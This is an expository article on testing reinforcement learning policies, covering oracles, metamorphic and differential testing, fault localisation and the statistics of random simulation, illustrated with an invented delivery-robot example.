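# Testing Reinforcement Learning Systems: Random Simulation, Fuzzing and Graph-Based Test Generation

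## The reinforcement learning system and the parts that can fail

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right answers. The program acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for what happens. Over many attempts, it shifts toward behavior that brings more reward. Engineers have used RL to train programs to play video games, park vehicles, balance humanoid robots and control traffic.

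Training produces a piece of software, which can have faults like any other. A trained controller may complete thousands of simulated runs and still crash from a starting position it rarely encountered during training. Testing in this field mostly means searching for situations that cause failures before the system goes into use, while verification tries to prove that no failure of a stated kind exists.

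### States, actions, rewards and policies

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a testing tool of the same name, introduces RL with the example of a spaceship that has to land on a planet. At each moment, the landing program receives the ship's position, its angle, its angular velocity and whether its legs touch the ground. The program can fire the main engine, the left thruster or the right thruster, or do nothing. During training, the program earns reward for landing in the target location.

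The situation at a given moment is the state, and the choice is the action. Training produces the policy, a rule that maps each state to an action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network that turns a list of numbers describing the state into a score for each action. Everything outside the policy (the ship's engines, the terrain, gravity) belongs to the environment, which takes the action and returns the next state and a reward. This repeats until the run, called an episode, ends. The full record of an episode's states, actions and rewards, in order, is a trajectory. Many papers call the policy the "agent".

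This loop is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) defines it as a tuple (S, s₀, A, P, R), where S is the set of states, s₀ the initial state and A the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π is a function from S to A, though some policies choose actions at random according to probabilities. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return of an episode with n steps is γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

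Real policies often receive only part of the state, so Gross and colleagues add an observation function that maps the state to that part.

### A delivery robot as an example

An invented example, simple enough to check by hand, illustrates these terms. A robot has to carry a parcel from a start point to a goal, either over a bridge that is sometimes slippery or along a side path. It has two actions, forward and turn.

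| State | Forward leads to | Turn leads to | Action of the policy under test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | bridge | side path | forward |
| Bridge | landing (probability 0.99) or skid (0.01) | start | forward |
| Side path | landing | skid | turn |
| Landing | goal | skid | forward |
| Skid | fall | fall | forward |
| Goal | the run ends | the run ends | none |
| Fall | the run ends | the run ends | none |

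Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The best policy turns at the start and goes forward twice. It reaches the goal in three steps every time, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. The policy in the last column also needs three steps, but it crosses the bridge and skids once in a hundred crossings, so its expected return is 0.99 × 0.729, or about 0.722. If training settles on the bridge early, switching to the best policy would raise the expected return by only about one percent. Once the robot always takes the bridge, it stops visiting the side path, so no further experience corrects the policy's choice of turning there.

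The policy therefore has two faults. It falls in one out of a hundred runs from the start, although a risk-free route exists. It also falls every time it starts on the side path, but runs from the start cannot reveal this because the policy never goes there by itself.

### Unsafe, bad and boundary states

Tappler and colleagues, who tested policies for the video game Super Mario Bros., classify states by how close they are to a safety violation. Entering an unsafe state, such as the robot's fall, is itself a violation. A bad state is one from which every policy ends in an unsafe state with probability 1. The skid is a bad state because the robot has not fallen yet, but both of its actions lead to the fall. In the game, a character dropping into a pit is in a bad state just before it loses a life.

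A boundary state is not itself bad, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state. The bridge, the side path and the landing are all boundary states. The start is not, since either action from it leads to a place from which the robot can still get through. The definition requires only a probability above zero, so it covers two different kinds of danger. On the side path and the landing, the danger depends entirely on the action chosen, because going forward is safe and turning is fatal. On the bridge, even going forward, the natural choice, fails one time in a hundred.

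A transition is a single step from one state to the next. It is unsafe if it ends in a bad or unsafe state, and safe otherwise. The robot has 11 transitions. Six are safe: start to bridge, start to side path, bridge to landing, bridge back to start, side path to landing, and landing to goal. Five are unsafe: the steps into the skid from the bridge, the side path and the landing, and the two steps from the skid to the fall, one for each action. "Safe" describes the step that happened, not the action taken. Going forward on the bridge, for example, produces a safe transition 99 times out of 100 and an unsafe one otherwise.

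A test case is a starting situation, given either as an initial state or as a forced sequence of actions, from which the policy acts alone. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses the environment's initial configuration as the test case and changes nothing after the policy's first action, so that the scenario stays authentic. A test case is valid if some policy could pass it. A test that starts on the skid is useless because every policy falls from there. Tappler and colleagues leave out such positions and place the policy at or near boundary states, where its choice of action still affects the outcome.

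The grading covers only one sort of failure, though. A robot that goes forward at the start and turns back on the bridge will shuttle between the two forever, never entering a bad state and never delivering the parcel. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates safety properties, which require that a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually does. One recorded run is enough to refute a safety property, but refuting a liveness property takes a formal argument, because no finite recording of the shuttling robot can rule out that it arrives later.

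### Three programs that can be wrong

An RL system contains three pieces of software: the environment, the training code and the trained policy. The environment is usually a simulator with two main functions, "reset", which begins a new episode, and "step", which takes an action and returns the result. The training code runs episodes and adjusts the policy. People write the environment and the training code by hand, so their faults are ordinary programming errors, such as friction with the wrong sign or an update that uses the wrong reward. The policy's logic is learned rather than coded, as Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*.

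You can't tell from a fall alone which of the three parts is at fault. If the robot skids on the real bridge one time in ten but the simulator's programmer typed 0.01 as the skid probability, the policy will look good in simulation and the real robot will fall ten times as often as expected. The turn on the side path is a fault of the policy, and it can occur even when the simulator and the training code have no bugs.

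Ordinary software testing is poorly suited to the policy. A programmer who tests a sorting routine supplies a list, compares the output with the known correct order, and can expect a test that passes once to pass again.

No document states the right action for a policy to take in each state. The closest substitute is the reward, but Lin and colleagues point out that a reward scores an action without labeling it right or wrong. The reward may also be a poor expression of what the designers want. The spaceship in Gross and colleagues' work can hit the ground too hard because its reward puts too much weight on landing fast. Tappler and colleagues tested their Mario policies at several stages of training and found a correlation of −0.7 between the frequency of failed safety tests and the mean reward. Policies with higher reward usually failed fewer safety tests, but a tester could not reliably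 infer safety from reward. Testers therefore need a separate rule, called the oracle, to decide whether a run passed or failed.

Testing is also difficult because the environment, the policy or both may be random, so the same test case can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026), in *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, list the resulting inconsistency in fault detection as one of the field's four main challenges. Testers usually respond by repeating each test. Tappler and colleagues, for example, ran each safety test ten times and reported how often it failed. But if the delivery robot were run ten times from its start, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of seeing no falls.

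The size of a system also makes it harder to test. The robot has seven states, but a landing spaceship has one for every combination of position and speed. *DreamTest* (2026), a paper on finding failures with a learned stand-in for the simulator, reports that such systems have too many possible starting configurations to enumerate, and that simulating a single test can take tens of seconds. Corso and colleagues stress that a failure is a trajectory rather than a single input, so the possibilities multiply with every step. With two actions, 20 steps already allow more than a million action sequences, which would take about four months to try at ten seconds a run.

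The last difficulty is that a policy's own actions determine which states it meets next, so a small error at one step alters the input at the following one. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, observe that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long run because errors compound. The visible failure can also come later than its cause. A robot that begins on the side path falls from the skid, where neither action would have saved it, so an engineer who examines only the last action before the fall will miss the mistake made one step earlier.

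### Completeness, efficiency, interpretability and coverage

Methods for testing policies differ in what they cost and in what their results are worth. Four yardsticks capture most of the difference.

Completeness is the degree to which a method can show that no failures of a given kind remain. Corso and colleagues relate it to how much the tester knows about the system's internals. White-box methods use this knowledge, and the strictest of them, formal verification, can either find a failure or prove that none exists. However, formal verification scales badly and often cannot handle large neural networks. Black-box testing uses only the system's inputs and behavior. Proving the absence of failures this way might take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples, so in practice testers try to find failures quickly, and their confidence grows slowly if they find none.

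A verification guarantee covers only the kind of property that was checked. Marzari and colleagues divide verification into step-wise and multi-step methods. A step-wise check might prove that a policy never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even with some sensor noise. This guarantee applies to a single decision, so a series of permitted decisions could still end in a collision. Specialists also use "complete" in a narrower sense when they call a verifier "sound and complete". A sound verifier never certifies a property that fails to hold, and a complete one always reaches a definite answer, given enough time.

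Efficiency is the number of simulator runs or hours needed to find failures. Lin and colleagues measure the effort needed to find the first failure, while *DreamTest* counts how many new failures a method finds within a fixed budget. The two measures can give different results, since a method may find one failure immediately and then keep finding the same one. Efficiency also depends on whether the tests can be reused for the next policy. Most methods run the policy under test while generating tests, so a retrained policy needs a new search. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead runs a set of differently behaving policies and keeps the test cases that are solvable but that many of the policies fail. Testers can then use the same tests on any later policy.

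There is a trade-off between completeness and efficiency, and Marzari and colleagues give figures for it on VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. An exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the entire region of inputs for which the network gives an unsafe output. RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, recovered 90.5 percent of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 percent. The faster method is clearly better for an engineer who wants to know roughly where a policy goes wrong, but it is not enough for someone who has to certify that the remaining tenth is harmless.

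Interpretability is how much a result explains. A report that the delivery robot's policy turns on the side path, and that turning there always causes a skid, is more useful than a report that run 57 ended in a fall. Mazouni and colleagues argue that a verifier's typical output, a yes or no with perhaps one counterexample, is not enough for software whose logic no one can read, because engineers need to understand a fault to repair it. They regard finding a failing test as only the first step.

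Policies also differ in how interpretable they are, which affects how long they take to verify. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses a policy's size and the time it needs to compute one action as proxies for interpretability. The researchers generated 500 random queries per environment, each asking whether any state in a given range makes the policy choose an action in a given range. A "no" amounts to a safety proof, and for queries with that answer, verification time fell steeply as the networks became simpler. Random queries are a poor substitute for the ones an engineer would care about, and the researchers say that nobody knows how to design queries that cover all the risks.

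Coverage is the share of a set, such as states, transitions or neurons inside the network, that a group of tests has exercised. Corso and colleagues introduce it as a way to decide when to stop testing, since the number of possible tests is infinite. For the delivery robot, the natural set is the 11 transitions. However many times the policy runs from the start, it can exercise at most five of them, three safe and two unsafe. Starting the robot on the side path adds a sixth. The other five involve actions that this policy never takes.

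So a low coverage figure doesn't necessarily mean the testing was careless. Corso and colleagues describe a similar problem with state coverage: in many systems only a small part of the state space is reachable, so tests can never cover all of it. A high figure doesn't mean the testing is complete, either. A thousand runs from the robot's start will almost certainly exercise all five available transitions, but they won't reveal the fault on the side path.

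### The size and shape of the field

Work on testing policies is recent. Mazouni and colleagues reviewed papers from 2018 to early 2023 and selected 18, more than half of them from 2022 or the first months of 2023. Five of the 18 cover formal verification and 13 cover testing. Four of the 13 testing papers feed altered images to a network without running a policy through a task, so even fewer papers addressed sequential decisions. Sunba and colleagues reviewed work from 2013 to May 2025 and found 49 studies, 57 percent of them from 2023 and 2024.

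Both reviews report similar weaknesses. Mazouni and colleagues found that many methods described as general need an expert to define how a test may vary for each new task, and that some oracles may flag correct behavior as faulty. They also found a lack of studies comparing methods. Sunba and colleagues list eleven gaps, including the lack of validation in real-world applications, and note that researchers often rely on simple tasks.

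A tally that Lin and colleagues take from the 2026 review supports this. Twelve papers used Cart Pole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Eight used Mountain Car, in which a car has to gather speed to climb out of a valley, and seven used Lunar Lander, which is similar to the spaceship example above. Only four used CARLA, a driving simulator. The first three tasks are small and take little compute, which makes them good for comparing methods, but success on them is weak evidence about a vehicle on a road. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for verification over many steps.

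## Deciding whether a run has failed, and whether the policy is to blame

An oracle decides whether a run passed or failed. After a failure, the tester also has to find out whether another policy could have avoided it. Both judgments would be easy if the tester knew the best action in every state. Software testers call the lack of a known right answer the oracle problem.

### Conditions, deadlines and reward thresholds

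The simplest oracle is a condition on the states in a trajectory, such as "the robot has fallen". Lin and colleagues use conditions of this kind, which differ from one environment to the next. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* gives the general form:

O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π))

Here exec(x, π) is the trajectory that policy π produces on test case x, and the criterion TC returns 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. The test case x consists of a starting state and a key that fixes all the simulator's random draws. If the policy makes no random choices, repeating a test always gives the same result.

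Many criteria include a deadline. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) counts a Mountain Car run as a crash unless the car passes position 0.5 within 200 steps. In CARLA, the vehicle has to reach its destination within 200 steps without a collision. A deadline turns a liveness property into one that a single recording can refute. A recording of the robot that shuttles forever between the start and the bridge shows no violation unless the robot has a deadline of, say, 20 steps. Deadlines also make verdicts somewhat arbitrary, since a car that arrives at step 201 gets the same verdict as one that hits a pedestrian.

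A tester can also set a threshold on the total reward. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for Acrobot, a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing up to a target height. A run is unsatisfactory if its total reward drops below −100. The reward falls by one point each step, so the threshold is equivalent to a limit of 100 steps.

Thresholds can mislead when the starting state varies. Suppose the delivery robot needs a return of at least 0.7 to pass. If it starts on the bridge, turns back and takes the side path, it reaches the goal in four steps for a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. It fails the test, even though every other route from the bridge carries some risk. If it starts in the skid, it can't avoid a low reward.

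### Failures that no policy could avoid

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, define blame by comparing a policy with the best possible one. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails when it starts in state s, and let P\*(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy achieves from s. The state s is a bug in π if P(π, s) > P\*(s). The robot example is small enough that we can work out both probabilities by hand.

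| Starting state | P(π, s) for the policy under test | P\*(s) | Bug? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.01 | 0 | yes |
| Bridge | 0.01 | 0 | yes |
| Side path | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Landing | 0 | 0 | no |
| Skid | 1 | 1 | no |

A fall from the skid therefore doesn't show whether the policy is at fault, but a fall from the side path is the policy's fault. A fall from the bridge is also a bug in the policy, since the robot could have turned back and gone around.

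In larger systems, P\* is impractical to compute because doing so means finding the best policy, which would remove the need to test a worse one. But blaming the policy for every failure can be badly wrong. In Lunar Lander, Eniser and colleagues searched for ways to avoid crashing from the states where their trained policy had failed, and found that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable. Those states came from random walks through the game, and other ways of generating tests would give a different share.

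Because of randomness, estimating P(π, s) takes many runs. Eniser and colleagues instead fix the simulator's random seed and check whether the policy fails while some other policy succeeds under the same seed. They call such a failure a seed-bug. It is usually, though not always, a real bug. If the side path also had a hidden risk of five percent, crossing the bridge, at one percent, would be the right choice from the start. But under a seed that makes only the bridge slippery, the crossing would still count as a seed-bug. In Lunar Lander, 98 percent of the seed-bugs that the researchers' main oracle reported were also bugs under the full definition.

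### Making the task easier

When testers of ordinary software don't know the right answer, they often compare two runs of the same program. On a map of two-way roads, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so a tester can check a route planner without knowing either distance. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. Gross and colleagues define it for a program P as a requirement that if inputs x and y are related in a certain way, then the outputs P(x) and P(y) must be related in another. A violation proves that the program is wrong, but a wrong program can also pass, such as a route planner that returns zero for every pair of towns.

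Eniser and colleagues use the relation that a policy should not do worse when its task becomes easier. They say that state t relaxes state s if, for every policy that starts in s, some policy that starts in t succeeds under every random seed with which the first one succeeds. In their Highway game, a car drives along a two-lane road with fast traffic on the left and slow traffic on the right. Removing another car ahead of it relaxes the state, because any sequence of driving decisions that avoided a crash with that car present also avoids one without it.

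Now suppose that the policy fails more often from the easier state t than from s. Then

P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t).

The first step holds because t is easier, the second because no policy beats the best one, and the third because the tester observed it. So P(π, t) is greater than P\*(t), which makes t a bug, and the tester does not need to compute P\*.

The oracle takes a test state and generates up to 500 harder variants, each with one small change, such as an extra car at a safe distance. It runs the policy 50 times from each state to estimate the failure rates, and reports a bug as soon as a harder variant has a lower estimated rate than the original. The changes have to be small, because a policy that fails in a state is unlikely to succeed in a much harder version of it.

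Highway is simple enough that the researchers could compute the right answers exactly and check the oracle against them. The exact method found 588.7 bugs on average and the metamorphic oracle found 553.2, or 94 percent as many. With one fixed seed per state, the figures were 79.8 and 71.2. These results are strong, but the researchers designed the game themselves. They had no exact answers for the other two tasks, Lunar Lander and BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground.

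The proof also assumes exact probabilities, but the oracle estimates them from only 50 runs. A state with a one percent failure rate will show no failures in 50 runs about 60 percent of the time, so two equally risky states can easily look different. With up to 500 comparisons for each test state, some of the reported bugs could be noise. Eniser and colleagues leave statistical confidence bounds to future work.

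The relation also can't show whether a policy is at fault when it fails both versions of a task. Suppose a crate sometimes sits on the side path, and the robot can push it aside by going forward. If the policy turns and falls whether or not the crate is there, it does no worse without the crate, so the oracle reports nothing.

The tester also has to decide what counts as easier. Eniser and colleagues did this by hand, removing cars, lowering the lunar surface and smoothing the ground under the walking robot. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) automates this step for classical planning, where the outcome of each action is certain and the tester has a full model of the task. It uses simulation relations, in which every step possible from one state has a matching step from the other, and the resulting states are related in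 the same way. These oracles found bugs much faster than oracles that search for a better plan, and combining the two kinds worked best in almost all cases.

The same idea works for rewards. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) requires the expected reward from the easier state to be at least as high as from the harder one. The test runs the policy the same number of times from both states, pairs the runs, and reports a bug only if the run from the easier state earns less in every pair. This rule guards against noise, but it misses most faults that show up only occasionally, such as the robot's one slip in a hundred crossings.

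### Rules about actions

Experts can often say how a policy's action should change when the situation changes, even if they can't say which action is best. In Gross and colleagues' example, a spaceship landing under stronger gravity should use more thrust. Earlier work on driving systems used rules such as slowing down by 25 percent in the rain. Mazouni and colleagues describe a 2018 method that redraws road images as rainy or snowy scenes and looks for inconsistent driving decisions.

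These checks take little compute because they compare single actions and do not need a full run. However, several actions may be equally good in a state, so a change of action isn't necessarily a mistake. Eniser and colleagues tested a simple rule of this type in Highway: if the policy succeeds in a harder state, it should choose the same first action in the easier one. On average, the rule caught 40.3 of the 79.8 true seed-bugs, or about half. This count excludes false alarms.

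*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that does not require trusting the rules in advance. It first extracts rules from the trained policy itself. In a PAC-Man game, one such rule is to go north if there is a pellet to the north, a particular ghost is to the west and no wall blocks either direction. A person then supplies the game's symmetries, which extend the rule to other directions, and the policy plays again with the extended rule overriding its own choices. If the reward rises, the policy had learned the right behavior in one direction but had not generalized it to the others. LEGIBLE found weaknesses in eleven environments, six PAC-Man games and five driving tasks. Unlike most oracles, it also explains each weakness by identifying the rule that the policy failed to generalize.

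### A second policy as the judge

Differential testing runs two programs that do the same job and looks for differences. For policies, it can show directly that a test is valid, because the test must be passable if another policy passes it.

Kang and colleagues use this check in their comparison of fuzzers. A CARLA test is a list of 66 numbers that set the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles, and nobody can write down all the conditions that make such a scene drivable. So Kang and colleagues run a second, independently trained policy, the validation policy, on the same test, and accept a failure only if the validation policy succeeds. In the robot example, a validation policy that always goes forward confirms the failure from the side path, but no validation policy could confirm a failure from the skid, because none could succeed there.

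The check undercounts whenever the validation policy fails a test that some better policy would pass. In random runs, the validation policies never failed in Mountain Car or BipedalWalker. In CARLA, the validation policy failed in 2.5 percent of random runs and the policy under test failed in 7.2 percent. If every validation failure fell on a scene where the policy under test also failed, the check would discard about a third of that policy's failures (2.5 out of every 7.2). If the two policies failed independently, it would discard only one in 40. The actual share is probably between these figures, since a scene that is hard for one policy tends to be hard for another. Some of the discarded scenes will be impossible for any policy, and discarding those is correct.

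Rates from random runs may also understate the problem, because a fuzzer deliberately looks for difficult scenes, where the validation policy may fail more often, even if it never failed in random runs. Kang and colleagues describe the check as conservative, which is fair because it protects the policy under test from false blame but excuses some real faults.

### A challenger trained on the policy's own test runs

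A second strong policy is not always available, and training one from scratch can take weeks for a large system. Delta, a tool by He et al., trains one on data from the testing process instead. It starts with two hours of ordinary fuzzing for safety failures and records every trajectory. It then trains a new policy, the challenger, on these recordings alone, without further access to the simulator (offline reinforcement learning). In a second two-hour phase, Delta starts both policies from the same states and reports an "optimality bug" wherever the challenger earns more reward. The aim is to find crashes and also poor decisions, such as a robot arm wasting energy.

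The researchers tested Delta on Cart Pole, Mountain Car, Acrobot and two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2D. They compared three offline training methods and trained 75 challengers in total. The best method, BCQ, keeps the challenger's actions close to those in the recordings. It led to an average of 2,518 reported bugs per environment, ranging from about 106 in Cart Pole to 5,450 in Acrobot.

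The challengers performed about as well as the original policies overall. In Acrobot, the BCQ challengers earned slightly less reward on average than the policy under test, yet they exposed the most bugs, because a challenger only has to do better from a particular starting state to reveal one.

Delta also found 50.2 percent more bugs on average than the best of three existing fuzzers in each environment. All four used the same challenger as the oracle, so this figure compares their searches for starting states and provides little evidence about the oracle's quality.

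The raw counts can mislead because Delta's default setting counts any difference in reward, however small. In Mountain Car, reaching the hilltop one step sooner is enough for a report. The 3,752 reports in that environment came from about 58 distinct regions of the starting positions, and when the researchers grouped the policy's trajectories by similarity, they found only three or four patterns of behavior. Better evidence that the reports matter is that further training on the challenger's superior runs raised the policy's average reward in all five environments.

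He and colleagues also argue that a challenger's failure to win confirms that the policy is close to optimal. The delivery robot example shows why this inference is weak. The robot's policy always turns on the side path, so every recording from there shows a turn followed by a fall. A challenger that sticks to recorded actions would never try going forward. It would tie with the policy from every starting state, which would make a policy with two faults look close to optimal. In larger environments, the challenger can copy good decisions from similar states or combine the best parts of different runs, but it still depends on how varied the recordings are. He and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend using Delta only after thorough safety testing.

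Delta's basic comparison assumes that the policy and the environment are deterministic. For random environments, Delta runs both policies five times from each state and applies a Mann-Whitney U test at a significance level of 0.05. In a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, it found 87.8 bugs on average, compared with 32.4 for the best existing fuzzer. Five runs are enough to detect a large, steady difference in reward, but they will usually miss a rare failure.

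### Test suites chosen by many policies

Running a group of policies can show more reliably than running one whether a test is passable, and it can also measure how hard the test is. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* combines both in one score, which is the fraction of policies that fail the test, or 0 if all of them fail. If four out of five policies fall from the robot's side path, the test scores 0.8. The skid scores 0 because every policy fails it. To keep the suite varied, the method sorts tests into a grid by how differently the policies behave and how confident they are in their first action, and keeps the hardest test in each cell.

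The experiments used compact versions of four Atari games. The researchers trained more than 100 policies for each game, ranked them by reward and assigned the best ones alternately to two groups. They used one group of 15 policies to select the tests, and the other group of 20 to measure how hard those tests were for policies that had no part in the selection. A test counted as failed if the game ended within ten steps.

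Tests selected using 15 policies were harder for the second group than tests selected because one policy failed them. The table shows the increase in average failure rate, in percentage points, for two sources of candidate tests.

| Source of candidates | Asterix | Breakout | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolutionary search using the difficulty score | 23 | 15 | 14 | 6 |
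| Failures of one policy, found by the fuzzer MDPFuzz | 5 | 17 | 10 | 6 |

The work of selection grows in proportion to the number of policies, but each added policy increases difficulty by less than the one before, so a small group provides much of the benefit.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many automatically generated tests may be invalid. The share of candidate tests that at least one policy passed ranged from about 40 to 90 percent. In Space Invaders, more than 60 percent of the failures that MDPFuzz found were on tests that none of the selecting policies passed. The researchers suspect that many of these tests are unsolvable but did not prove it.

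A larger group of policies reduces the undercounting that occurs with a single validation policy, but can't eliminate it. A solvable test that all 15 policies fail gets the same score as an impossible one. All the policies in this experiment came from the same training script, so if that script gave them a shared weakness, the tests that expose it would be dropped from the suite. Developers would arguably most want to see those tests.

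### Finding the decision that caused the failure

Knowing that a starting state is a bug does not tell an engineer which decision to fix. The robot's starting state is a bug, but going forward from it is not yet a mistake, because the robot can still turn back on the bridge. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) look for the exact step at which a policy loses its chance of staying safe. They call a state safe if some policy avoids every unsafe state from there, whatever the random outcomes. A fault is a decision made in a safe state that can lead to a state that isn't safe. The robot has exactly two faults, going forward on the bridge and turning on the side path.

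Their method works backward through a run that ended in an unsafe state. At each state, it searches for any alternative policy that would have stayed safe, and stores the results for reuse at earlier states. For a robot that slipped on the bridge, the search finds no safe policy once the robot is skidding. One step earlier, it finds that turning back would have worked, so the method attributes the failure to the decision to go forward.

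This could be very slow, but safety is an easier goal than optimality. The alternative policy doesn't have to deliver the parcel or earn any reward, so a robot that shuttles between the start and the bridge forever is good enough. Jain and colleagues found that their search often succeeded quickly because it ran into such loops. They tested it on neural-network policies for planning puzzles, control tasks and a truck that must not drive past the end of its line. The search took a fraction of a second for almost all states. It identified at least one fault in 86 percent of the failed runs, and usually only one.

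The researchers also measured how much an alternative policy must differ from the original. From the side path, the robot needs one changed decision. From the start it needs two, turning there and then going forward on the side path, and from the bridge it needs three. This count could help an engineer judge how much work a repair will take. However, limiting the search to one or two changes did not help it confirm bugs faster, and made it miss many. A loop may repeat the same changed decision endlessly, so the limit rules out the solutions that made the full search quick.

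The method requires a model that lists every possible outcome of every action, but most simulators return only one outcome at a time. It also ignores how likely the outcomes are. If the robot could not turn back on the bridge, no policy could guarantee its safety there, and the blame would shift to the decision to go forward from the start, even if the bridge were slippery only once in a million crossings.

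## Random testing in a simulator

Random testing is the simplest way to look for failures, and researchers often use it as the baseline for other methods. The tester draws a starting situation at random, lets the policy act until the episode ends, and uses the oracle to record a pass or a failure. After many repetitions, the share of failed runs estimates the policy's failure rate. The tester doesn't need to know how the policy works internally or how it was trained.

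### How many runs it takes

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of all runs and the runs are independent. A single run passes with probability 1 − p, so n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The delivery robot falls with probability 0.01 in each run from its usual start. The chance of seeing at least one fall is 63 percent in 100 runs and reaches 95 percent in 299. For a failure that is ten times rarer, reaching 95 percent takes 2,995 runs, about ten times as many.

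*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) builds this calculation into a tool for ordinary Python tests. The programmer sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the tolerable risk of missing a violation. The tool then calculates how many runs are needed and stops at the first failure. In one trial task, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice and moves in its intended direction only a third of the time. A policy with little training exceeded the limit of 100 steps in about 0.2 percent of runs. With the acceptable rate set at 0.1 percent, the tool ran up to 2,995 episodes and detected the violation in 99 of 100 repetitions.

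A single failure doesn't show that a policy's failure rate is above the limit. A policy that fails in 0.5 percent of runs meets a limit of one percent, but it would fail a 299-run test that allows no failures about 78 percent of the time.

The same formula bounds the failure rate when no run fails. After n clean runs, the 95 percent upper bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n. A thousand clean runs therefore bound the rate at about 0.3 percent. If the true rate were higher, a thousand clean runs would occur less than one time in 20.

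If some runs fail, the tester can use the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure rate. For k failures in n runs, this bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with a small chosen probability, such as ten percent. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) calculated in *CORE-RL* how many runs it takes to show with 90 percent confidence that a policy fails at most five percent of the time.

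| Failures observed | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The closer the observed failure rate is to the limit, the more evidence the tester needs. GS and colleagues suggest starting small and adding runs while certification still looks feasible. This saves time, but it weakens the guarantee unless the tester corrects for checking the results repeatedly. A policy that fails exactly five percent of the time has a ten percent chance of passing 45 runs without a failure. If the tester extends the test to 77 runs after a single failure in the first 45, the policy's overall chance of passing rises to about 14.5 percent.

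Testing under several conditions creates a similar problem, because each condition is another chance for a lucky result. GS and colleagues correct for this by requiring stronger evidence in each condition. One of their policies, which drives a simulated car, failed in 4.6 percent of 10,000 runs. With the correction for nine noise settings, the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1 percent, just over the limit. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9 percent and the policy would have passed.

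All these figures hold only if the runs are independent. If the robot is run a thousand times with the same random seed, every run gives the same result, so the thousand runs provide no more evidence than one.

### When failures are rare

Randomly testing a well-trained policy can take more episodes than training it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested several versions of a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical version fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testers would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall. The average wait for a first fall was 77 hours.

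Estimating the failure rate takes more episodes than finding one failure. Uesato and colleagues needed about 510,000 random episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, 95 percent of the time. They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies saved at different points in training. By the end of the random evaluation, 36 of the policies had never fallen, so the results could not be used to choose among those 36.

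Some safety standards are too strict to check by random testing alone. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a tester needs about three billion failure-free runs to show that a program fails at most once in a billion runs. At ten seconds a run, this would take one machine about 950 years. The paper proposes proving that most inputs are safe and sampling only the rest. If the unproved inputs make up one millionth of expected use, they can fail up to one time in a thousand without breaking the overall limit, and about 3,000 failure-free runs would show this. But this requires a proof for almost all expected use, which is hard to get for a neural network acting over many steps.

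### Faults that no number of runs can reveal

The formula applies only to failures that the test runs can reach. From its usual start, the delivery robot can exercise only five of its 11 transitions, and 299 runs give about a 95 percent chance of seeing all five. The turn on the side path has probability zero in these runs, so even a million of them would not test it.

Random starting states solve this problem. Suppose each test begins at the start, on the bridge, on the side path or on the landing, with equal probability. The tester leaves out the skid because no policy can pass from there. Each test has a one in four chance of beginning on the side path, where the policy always fails, so 11 tests are enough to find the fault with more than 95 percent probability.

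Even then, the tests do not cover transitions that follow actions this policy never takes. To cover those, the tester has to force actions on the robot or run a different policy.

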